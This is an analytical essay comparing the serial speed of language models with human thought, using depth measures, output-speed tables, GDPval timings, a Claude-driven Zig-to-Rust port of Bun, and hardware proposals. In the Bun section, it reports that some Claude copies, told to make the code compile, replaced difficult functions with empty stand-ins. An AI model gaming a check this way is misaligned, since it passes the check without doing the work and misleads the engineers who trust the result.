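Researchers have begun to count the steps that a language model must perform in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Their measure is also relevant to speed. They treat the model's arithmetic as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and define the circuit's depth as the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Multiplications that don't depend on one another together add only one step. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, so four numbers take two.

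A tiny network with one input, one output and two layers of four artificial neurons has a depth of 9. The first layer takes 2 steps, the second takes 4 and the output takes 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with between 1 billion and 27 billion adjustable numbers. One forward pass has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest, for the longest text each can take in. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's pass.

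At three quarters of a word per token, the largest model needs about 15,500 sequential steps per word. If each step took one clock cycle at 2 GHz, the model would produce a word in 8 microseconds, about 50,000 times faster than speech. At eight cycles per step, it would be about 6,000 times faster. The model needs roughly 200 steps per neural cycle, or about 1,600 clock cycles at eight cycles per step. Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance of 1,000 is close to what a language model's arithmetic requires, even though they reached it by thinking about neurons.

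The A100 in Erdil's example spends more than a thousand clock cycles on each step in the chain, so most of the gap between 15 and 10,000 comes from how chips organise work and move data. The older figure of a million would leave only 800 cycles per word at 2 GHz, but even the smallest Gemma model has about 6,000 steps per word. Such a model could reach a million-fold speedup at that clock rate only if a much shallower circuit gave the same results. Such a circuit may exist, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the number of steps.

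Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth in models with published weights mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who announced that the depth of the company's current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Producing a token therefore takes roughly as long a chain of operations in 2026 as it did in 2023, although models have become far more capable.

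### Whether a token is a step of thought

The worked example compares one written word with one spoken word, but people can think for a long time before they speak, and so can models. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought, or working notes, before its answer. Its speed on a problem depends on how many tokens the notes take:

speedup = human time for the problem / (number of tokens × time per token)

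*PhySense* (2025) tested language models on physics problems that have short solutions from basic principles. Reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens per problem and other models about 1,000, while human physicists often needed about 100. At 50 tokens per second, a reasoning model would take 200 seconds to produce 10,000 tokens, which is three times faster than a physicist who needed ten minutes. If the model needed only 100 tokens, it would finish in two seconds and be 300 times faster than the physicist.

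The comparison overstates the difference in the amount of thinking, because the 100 tokens leave out the physicist's silent thoughts. The models also date from early 2025. Still, the example shows that a model can write 11 times faster than people talk but have a much smaller speed advantage on a whole problem.

Producing one token can also accomplish more than one human step. A person adding 36 and 59 adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens, while a large model can usually give 95 as its next token. The advantage is much larger for questions about a long text. A person might take six hours to read a book, but a model processes its input largely in parallel and may produce its first token within a few minutes or less.

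Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in producing one token, a forward pass does a vast amount of parallel work but only a limited amount in sequence, so a model must write out intermediate results when a problem needs more sequential steps. Some proposed designs would remove this limit by feeding the model's internal numbers back into it without turning them into words. Such a model could do a great deal of sequential thinking between one visible token and the next, so its output speed would be a poor measure of how fast it thinks.

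Psychologists have tested whether models write more tokens on the questions that take people longer. If they do, tokens are at least a consistent unit for comparing machine and human thinking. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content moderation dilemmas* (2025) describes an earlier study of seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and logic puzzles. The correlation between the number of tokens in the model's notes and people's average response time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across the tasks. Squaring these figures shows that token counts account for 12 to 79 percent of the variation in people's times.

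Longer questions take longer to read, which could produce such a correlation without any similarity in the thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length on tasks where people choose the best explanation of some facts, and the correlation remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested that model and a smaller one on six tasks at three settings of reasoning effort and found nearly the same match with human times at each setting.

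The results are weaker for judgements of probability. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models wrote longer notes about questions on which people's answers varied more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The correlation between the length of the notes and people's response times was at most 0.25.

None of these correlations shows how many tokens equal one second of human thought. A model that used ten times as many tokens on every question would have the same correlation with human times but would be ten times slower. Token counts are reasonable for comparing how hard two questions are for the same model, but the whole task is a safer unit for measuring speedup.

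That choice has its own difficulty, since the speedup then depends on the task. Erdil remarked that by the logic of those who say GPT-4 thinks faster than people, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter he was answering accepted this and suggested comparing speeds on the harder tasks that both systems can do.

### Ten bits per second

The second factor also depends on how many neural cycles people need. Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second casts some doubt on the classic argument that human thought is slow because neurons are slow.

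To get their figure, Zheng and Meister chose tasks with a clear standard of success. For each task, they calculated the information needed to pick out the person's action from all possible actions, then divided it by the time taken. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. When the options have different probabilities p, the information is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the options. They ignored differences that don't matter for the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

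Some competitions can be used to separate thinking from movement. In one event, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. In another event, a contestant memorises the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which carries 226 bits.

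| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English at 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising an object | 30 to 50 |

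Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20 bits per second, which leaves out the last three rows of the table. Zheng and Meister think the speech figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Using their estimate of one bit per character for typed English, a conversation at 196 words per minute carries 16 bits per second. The spread in the table doesn't affect their main point, since the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

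Single neurons do not obviously limit how fast a person can transmit information. A spike carries about 2 bits, so a neuron that fires a few times per second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. At AI Impacts' lower estimate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, a neuron would transmit 0.2 to 4 bits per second, and a few dozen neurons at most would match the person's rate. Zheng and Meister found a similar contrast in flies. A tethered fly's turning movements carried 0.62 bits per second about the motion around it, roughly a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system carries.

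They reject the explanation that neurons are too noisy or that the brain keeps many spare copies of them. A fibre in the optic nerve can time its signal to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the monkey can. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the field of view, with little overlap.

Zheng and Meister attribute a large part of the gap to the senses working in parallel while thought is serial. The visual cortex works on about 10,000 patches of the image at once, but people follow one conversation at a time at a party, and chess grandmasters consider one line of moves at a time. Zheng and Meister discuss a possible evolutionary reason. The first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place, so it never needed to work on two routes at once. Abstract thought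 may have taken over the same machinery.

Psychologists have long suggested that all tasks compete for a central resource in the brain, but nobody has convincingly identified it. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as a monkey does. The human prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that handles planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister speculate that people may need so many neurons to switch rapidly among thousands of small tasks.

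These findings weaken the inference from slow neurons to slow thought, but they don't refute it. The memory champion who learned 52 cards in 12.74 seconds spent about a quarter of a second on each, enough for around 50 neural steps of five milliseconds. If recognising and storing a card takes that many steps in sequence, slow neurons do limit its speed, however much information each neuron could carry. The rate in bits also depends heavily on the kind of task. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second, but this low rate doesn't mean that the player's mind has slowed down.

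The reason for the human rate doesn't matter for a copied brain. If every neuron in the copy runs a thousand times faster, any bottleneck among them does too, and the copy acts at 10,000 bits per second. The human rate gives little guidance for a machine with another design. By the measure Zheng and Meister used for typing, a language model that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 190 bits per second, 19 times as much as their expert typist. Its speed depends on the length of its chain of operations and how quickly the hardware runs them.

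## How much faster than people language models are today

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its strongest model, writes about 45 tokens per second. Erdil calculated 50 for the chips of early 2024. The leading models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, but they write at about the same speed.

The Astra figure dates from November 2026 and comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By then OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

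### Output speed in autumn 2026

The table below compares output speeds with the human rates for conversation, silent reading and copy typing. Besides the Astra measurement, it draws on several sources:

- *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It also mentions a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed.
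- *Gemini Takes the Lead* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, from the same publisher, cover two of Google's models.
- Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* compares a mid-priced Anthropic model with a small open model from Google.
- Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks models by speed as of October 2026.
- *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a 2025 test of Meta's Llama model on chips that the company Cerebras designs specially for AI.

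| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Times speech | Times reading | Times typing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | November 2026 | 45 | 10 | 9 | 39 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 52.8 | 12 | 10 | 46 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Sonnet 5, highest effort | autumn 2026 | 84 | 19 | 16 | 73 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 108.6 | 25 | 21 | 95 | *Gemini Takes the Lead* |
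| Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) | autumn 2026 | 112 | 26 | 21 | 98 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | July 2026 | about 132 | 30 | 25 | 115 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 204 | 47 | 39 | 178 | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| K2 Horizon (375 billion parameters, 23 billion active) | October 2026 | 1,109 | 255 | 210 | 967 | Artificial Analysis |
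| Llama on Cerebras chips (70 billion parameters) | 2025 | 1,500 | 344 | 284 | 1,308 | *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* |
| Celeris-1 | October 2026 | 1,521 | 349 | 288 | 1,326 | Artificial Analysis |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The table gives the parameter count for models whose names include it. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of Astra.

Neither of the two strongest models in the October ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was among the four fastest. K2 Horizon gets part of its speed from a design that uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis lists the speeds of K2 Horizon and Celeris-1 without naming the hardware. The Llama model on the Cerebras chips was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A buyer who wants the best available answers therefore gets them at about 10 times the speed of speech,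 or about 30 times with a fast mode like the one for Opus 5.

Measurements of the same model also vary. Artificial Analysis reported 54 tokens per second for Astra on one occasion and 37 on another, which would put it at 12 or 8 times the speed of speech.

At 45 tokens per second, Astra produces about 2,000 words per minute. According to Rayner's review, readers begin to lose much of their understanding at half that speed. Anyone who has to read the whole output is already slower than the model, so a faster stream would save them very little time.

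### Why a fast model can take minutes to answer

Astra is a reasoning model, and users choose how much effort it puts into its working notes. The next table shows Artificial Analysis' results for the five effort settings. The score is the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

| Effort | Score | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
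|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 19.2 | 200 |

Output speed is almost the same in every row, but a task takes six times as long at maximum effort as at low effort because the model writes more tokens at the higher settings. Gaining the last two points on the score doubles the time.

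A model can take longer to start its answer than to write it. At maximum effort, a user who asks for 375 words (500 tokens) waits 200 seconds for the first word and another 11 seconds for the rest. The overall rate is 106 words per minute, half the speed of conversation and twice the speed of typing. This comparison favors people a little, because the human rates leave out the time a person would need to think before typing. Most other models start sooner. In another test, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 214 seconds for Astra, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models at a similar price.

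A model at 100 tokens per second can be slow in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Astra wrote an average of 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 needed 78,000 for the same score. (Astra's average has since risen, because the company changed some of its tests. At 45 tokens per second, 19.2 minutes per task is about 52,000 tokens.)

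Suppose the 100-token model also needs 27,000 tokens for a task, and that its final answer is a 1,000-word memo.

1. Writing 27,000 tokens takes 270 seconds. The memo itself is about 1,300 tokens, or 13 of those seconds.
2. The model stops now and then to search for something or run a program. On one set of office tasks, Astra took 24 turns, meaning rounds in which the model writes something and then receives a result. If each result takes five seconds to arrive, the waits add two minutes.
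3. The memo is ready after six and a half minutes, so the user has received 154 words per minute.

Output speed alone suggests that this model is 87 times as fast as an average typist, who would need 19 minutes to copy a 1,000-word memo. Measured by when the finished memo arrives, the model is only three times as fast. Raising its output speed fifteenfold, to 1,500 tokens per second, would cut the writing time to 18 seconds but leave the two minutes of waiting, so the whole task would be less than three times as fast as before.

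Artificial Analysis' times per task count only the time the model spends writing, which excludes such waits, the delay before the first token and any other overhead. Tests in which a model operates a computer include more of the delays. On one of these, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and scores 72.6 percent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes about 75 minutes and scores 65.7 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's own simulations of the delays.

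Much of the improvement between the two models may come from using fewer tokens. In Artificial Analysis' programming tests, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that uses fewer tokens can finish sooner without writing any faster, so measuring output speed would miss the gain.

Failed attempts also add time. A model that succeeds on two out of three tries needs one and a half tries on average, and someone has to find out which tries failed.

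### Machine time and expert time on the same tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, timed models and professionals on the same work. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

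The time comparison rests on three averages for that subset:

- The human time, H, is 404 minutes. The professionals reported it themselves, and other experts checked their figures.
- The review time, R, is 109 minutes. The researchers took it from software that recorded how long each expert spent on a first assessment.
- The model's time, M, comes from the logs of OpenAI's service.

Patwardhan and colleagues call H divided by M the naive ratio. For GPT-5 it is 90, which means the model finished in about four and a half minutes.

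They then asked what happens if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. With w as the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, w was 39 percent, so the sum is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The expert would have needed 404 minutes alone, so the speedup is 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39.

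| Model | Share of comparisons won | Model alone | One try, then the expert does it | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times faster | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The slowest model in the table would have helped the experts most, while the fastest would have slowed them down because of the time spent reviewing work they could not use.

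By the same formula, a faster model would have helped little. If GPT-5 had finished every task instantly, M would be zero, and the speedup for a single try would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. A better model would have helped more. With w at 80 percent, a single try would make the expert 2.1 times faster, and with w at 100 percent, 3.6 times faster. After that, only shorter reviews would help.

The 1.12 speedup is probably too low. The calculation assumes the expert redoes every task on which graders preferred the human's work, even though much of the model's work was still usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the expected time would fall to 185 minutes and the speedup would be 2.2. The researchers also point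 out that a real user would improve the instructions after a failed try and review faster with practice. The calculation leaves out time for checking the professionals' work, which employers often have somebody do.

Other choices favour the models. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries contained catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and the calculation leaves out the harm such mistakes would do. The instructions also contained everything the model needed, while in ordinary work it takes time to find out what the task is. In a separate test with shorter, vaguer instructions, GPT-5 did worse.

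The 90-fold figure applies only to work that nobody checks. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models win more often, so their speedup with review should be higher. But that speedup cannot exceed 404 / 109, or 3.7, as long as an expert spends 109 minutes on each review.

### The port of Bun

A software project from May 2026 had a much larger speedup. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Mistakes in releasing memory by hand, as Zig requires, had caused many of Bun's crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Translating all 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

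Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Nobody tried the port by hand, so his estimate of how long it would take people is a guess. He has the experience to make one, but also an interest in the result.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down as a guide. He tested the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Copies of Claude worked in groups in which one wrote or corrected a piece of code, two looked for mistakes, and one applied their corrections. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows over the 11 days, with at most about four running at once and 16 copies in each. At the peak, roughly 64 copies together added 1,300 lines per minute.

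None of that code worked at first. According to the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, the copies finished the first translation in about two days, then took about 12 hours to remove the errors that stopped it from compiling. Sumner counts about 16,000 of these errors. Most of the remaining time went to making the program pass its tests. Failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full test run, and a few days later the program passed every test on all six types of computer.

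Retries and waits also slowed the work. Early on, some copies ran commands that undid the work of others, and Sumner had to stop and change their instructions. When told to make the code compile, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. One slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

Claude wrote 690 million output tokens before Sumner merged the change, which added 1,009,272 lines. That is about 680 tokens per added line. A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so the merged code accounts for about 1.5 percent of what Claude wrote. The rest was notes, reviews, corrections and discarded versions.

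#### Serial speed and parallel copies

Eleven days is 33 times shorter than a year and 100 times shorter than the three years of work by one engineer. Most of the 100-fold speedup came from running many copies of the model at once.

Sumner doesn't give the output speed of a single copy. If it was the same as that of Claude Opus 5, 52.8 tokens per second, one copy writing without a break would have needed 3,630 hours, or 151 days, for the 690 million tokens. Three engineers working 2,000 hours a year each would have put in 6,000 hours. The 100-fold speedup then divides into three parts:

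| Source of the gain | If a copy writes 52.8 tokens per second | If a copy writes 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One copy compared with one engineer, per hour of work | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| Working day and night instead of 2,000 hours a year | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |
| Several copies at once | 14 times | 7.3 times |
| All three together | 100 times | 100 times |

By this estimate, an hour of one copy's work was worth about two or three hours of an engineer's. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the time a single copy would have spent waiting for tests to run. If the engineers could have done the job in six months instead of a year, an hour of the copy's work would have been worth between 0.8 and 1.6 hours of an engineer's.

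The gain from parallel work was smaller than the number of copies suggests. All the copies together averaged 726 tokens per second over the 11 days, as much as 14 copies would produce at 52.8 tokens per second without pausing. The other 50 or so would have been idle, waiting or reading. The work also had to be done partly in sequence, because the copies had to write the program before it could compile, and it had to compile before anyone could test it.

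*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's log, reports a median of nine seconds between commits, which are saved batches of changes. It treats this as the time Claude needs to write one batch. But up to 64 copies of Claude were working at once, so the interval better reflects their combined output. If 64 copies took turns, each would commit about once every ten minutes.

Translating a program suits language models unusually well. The files can easily be divided among many copies of a model, and the old code defines what the new code should do. Bun also already had a test suite with over a million checks, so Claude could find most of its mistakes without human help. Anthropic reports that its developers translated ten other code packages within a month, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. Work without such tests would need more human checking, as the GDPval tasks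 did.

People still did some of the work. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and 88 of the commits in the log came from his computer. He and his colleagues then went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. By early July, two months after the start, Anthropic was using the new version in one of its products, but the Bun team had released it to the public only as a preview.

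### The distance to a million

The measured speedups range from below one, for GPT-4o with review, to about 1,300, for the fastest model compared with a typist. The table shows how far some of them fall short of a million, both as a factor and in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Comparison | Speedup | Missing factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and a reviewing expert, compared with the expert alone | 1.1 | 890,000 | 5.9 |
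| One copy of Claude compared with one engineer, per hour, on Bun | 1.7 to 3.1 | 320,000 to 600,000 | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra compared with speech | 10 | 97,000 | 5.0 |
| The Bun port compared with three engineers, in calendar time | 33 | 30,000 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 without review, compared with an expert | 90 | 11,000 | 4.0 |
| Celeris-1 compared with speech | 349 | 2,900 | 3.5 |
| Celeris-1 compared with typing | 1,326 | 750 | 2.9 |

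The classic prediction concerns serial speed. The Bun port's 33-fold speedup should not count towards it, because most of that speedup came from running copies in parallel. The comparison of Astra with speech is closest to what the prediction describes, because it measures one stream from a model of about human ability on many tasks. Astra's speed in that comparison is five orders of magnitude below the predicted speed. A speed 10,000 times that of humans, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible on existing hardware, would be about 1,000 times Astra's speed and 29 times that of Celeris-1.

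## Whether faster hardware could recover the missing factor, and at what price

The time a language model takes to write its way through a task is roughly the product of three numbers:

time = tokens written × sequential steps per token × time per step

GPT-6 Astra at its standard speed would have to run about 97,000 times faster to be a million times faster than speech. All three numbers could fall. Models write far more tokens than their users read, and an A100 takes over a thousand clock cycles for each step in a chain of arithmetic.

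### Branwen's ten routes

Gwern Branwen makes the most optimistic detailed case in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. He starts from the Cerebras test, in which the Llama model finished its task in 1,500 milliseconds. He lists ten ways to go faster and would not be surprised if together they cut the time to about 10 milliseconds.

Some possible speedups reduce the number of tokens. Engineers could design a programming language for models instead of people, with a very large standard library and a vocabulary in which one token can express a lot. Developers could train a model to write terser notes with fewer dead ends, or to replace the notes with a few forward passes on its internal numbers. Several copies could also work on the same problem in parallel, each writing short notes, while another copy picks the best result.

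Other changes reduce the steps per token. Developers can store a model's weights with fewer bits, delete weights that matter little, train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or fuse several layers into one wide layer. In the extreme case, they would retrain the model into an irregular network of logic gates with no layers.

The remaining ways to gain speed shorten each step. They include faster clocks with heavy cooling, chips more specialised than Cerebras's, weights wired permanently into the chip, and photonics, which computes with light. Branwen imagines a chip that draws kilowatts and runs at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant.

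Cutting the time from 1,500 milliseconds to 10 is a 150-fold gain, so dividing each of the three numbers by a little more than five would be enough. At 1,500 tokens per second, the task involved at most 2,250 tokens. An average typist would need 33 minutes to copy that much text, so a machine that produced it in 10 milliseconds would be about 200,000 times faster than the typist.

Branwen doesn't estimate how much each route would contribute, and the gains may not simply multiply, because a smaller model often needs longer notes to solve the same problem. His comparison with virtual-reality headsets, which draw a new scene every 10 milliseconds on battery power, is also weaker than it seems, because a headset can calculate parts of a picture in parallel, while a language model normally needs each token before it can compute the next. A clock rate of 100 GHz is more than ten times the highest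 that engineers had reached with extreme cooling by 2022.

### What companies have tried

Companies have since taken several of these routes. In early 2026, OpenAI tried GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of a programming model that runs on Cerebras chips. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*, OpenAI claimed it produces more than 1,000 tokens per second. Models have also begun to use fewer tokens, as Astra did in Artificial Analysis' programming tests.

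In August 2026, OpenAI offered a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, which is up to 14 times the model's standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*). This is the best evidence that a leading model can write much faster than ordinary services do.

Cerebras also timed whole tasks in its own test on GDPval, and Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard service with no loss of quality. If text generation was 14 times faster, about 12 percent of the original time went to something else.

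The start-up Taalas has wired the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, into a chip called the HC1, which can run only that model. Taalas reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, or 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so each takes about 1.8 microseconds, less than half the time an A100 needs for its smallest matrix multiplication. The chip costs a twentieth as much to build as Cerebras's and uses a tenth of the power, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026).

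| System | Status | Tokens per second | Times speech | Factor still missing from a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | measured | 45 | 10 | 97,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | limited preview, maker's figure | up to 750 | 172 | 5,800 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | research preview, maker's figure | over 1,000 | 230 | 4,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 on several Taalas chips | simulated | 12,000 | 2,800 | 360 |
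| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas HC1 | maker's figure | 17,000 | 3,900 | 260 |

The simulated result for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, comes from The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. If the result holds up, wired chips could run fairly large models almost as fast as small ones. The HC1 itself is better evidence about speed than about thought, because its model is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. According to a reader's summary of the company's website in the forum thread *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, the chip also stores each weight in only three bits, which tends to make a model less accurate.

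The HC1 is 11 times faster than the Cerebras system in Branwen's example. To finish the task in 10 milliseconds at that speed, a model could use only about 170 tokens, including its notes. It would have to use 13 times fewer tokens than the original model and be at least as good.

A wired chip also can't switch to a better model, although its owner can make small adjustments to the one it has. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports data from Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests to many models. Use of a model on Vercel peaked within a month of release and then had a half-life of about six weeks. Vercel's customers can switch unusually easily, so other users probably stay longer. But a chip takes months to manufacture, so many of its customers could have moved to another model by the time it arrives. Wired chips therefore suit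 jobs for which an old model remains good enough.

### A multiplier for every connection

In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the commenter who wanted to give every connection its own circuit also estimated the hardware needed for a model the size of GPT-3, with a separate multiplier for each of its 175 billion weights.

The estimate starts from the number of multipliers in an H100. The commenter divided the chip's advertised 1,979 trillion operations per second by two, since each multiplication comes with an addition, and then by its clock rate of 1.755 GHz:

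1,979 trillion / 2 / 1.755 billion ≈ 563,800 multipliers

175 billion / 563,800 ≈ 310,000 chips

The true number of chips is probably about twice as high, because Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion includes multiplications that the chip can skip when half of the weights are zero. The estimate also leaves out the separate circuits needed to multiply numbers the model has just calculated from the text.

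At 700 watts each, 310,000 chips would draw 217 megawatts. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost about $9 billion. The commenter repeated a rumour that one copy of GPT-4 ran on 128 H100s. If so, the dedicated machine would need about 2,400 times as many chips.

The commenter concluded that the machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain, but again got that figure by dividing a clock rate by a firing rate. The commenter later allowed ten cycles for each layer, which gives a better idea of the machine's speed as a language model. A pass through GPT-3's 96 layers would then take 960 cycles, or 0.55 microseconds. The machine would write 1.8 million tokens per second, about 420,000 times the speed of speech.

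Erdil's objection to a machine on the scale of a brain is that its 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. That size would also keep its clock rate low. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if a clock signal had to reach the whole machine within one cycle, the clock could tick at most 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the 1,000 cycles per second that the commenter assumed for the brain.

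The commenter's answer was to divide the machine into about 10,000 chips joined by optical links. This removes that ceiling because each chip would have its own clock, but a signal still needs time to cross the cluster of chips that computes one layer. Erdil made much the same point about the time per token.

The speed the reply recovers depends on the size of one cluster. The commenter's brain had 187 layers, so each layer's equal share of two square kilometres is a square about 100 metres wide. Light crosses it in a third of a microsecond, compared with a millisecond for one layer of neurons, so the limit rises from 300 to about 3,000 times human speed. One layer of the 175-billion-weight model would fill a square only 1.8 metres wide, which light crosses in 6 nanoseconds. That delay takes up the full allowance of ten cycles, so the machine would run slower than 420,000 times the speed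 of speech unless engineers stacked the chips.

Two changes could shrink the machine. The commenter expected future processors to skip connections with a weight of zero, as brains in effect do, and thought this might make the same silicon 100 times faster. The other change is to use fixed weights with few bits, which need much simpler circuits than general multipliers. At the HC1's density of 8 billion weights per chip, 175 billion weights would fit on 22 chips. But the HC1 takes about 300 times longer per layer than the ten cycles the commenter allowed, so it saves silicon partly by running more slowly.

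Much of the delay in ordinary chips comes from moving data. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that graphics chips have to fetch a model's weights from separate memory repeatedly as they generate text. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, writing 750 tokens per second in one stream means reading 75 terabytes per second, over 20 times what one H100 can read from its memory. Cerebras builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, and divides the layers among several wafers so that the weights stay in place. The speed of light sets a more distant limit. At a million times the speed of speech, a model would have 0.23 microseconds per token, in which light travels 69 metres. With 100 layers, that leaves 69 centimetres of signal path per layer, which is enough for a compact machine but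 not for one that fills a building.

### What a fast component proves

News reports sometimes present a very fast component as if it were a very fast brain. In 2022, MIT researchers built an artificial synapse that ran a million times faster than their earlier version, according to Zewe (2022) in *New hardware offers faster computation for artificial intelligence, with much less energy*. It was also about a million times faster than the synapses in a human brain. Landymore repeated the number for a general audience in *MIT Claims New Artificial Neuron 1 Million Times Faster*, whose headline calls the device a neuron although it imitates a synapse. *Tiny Protonic Programmable Resistors Deliver Analog Synapse Processing Power for Efficient AI* put the same device's speed advantage at only 10,000 times.

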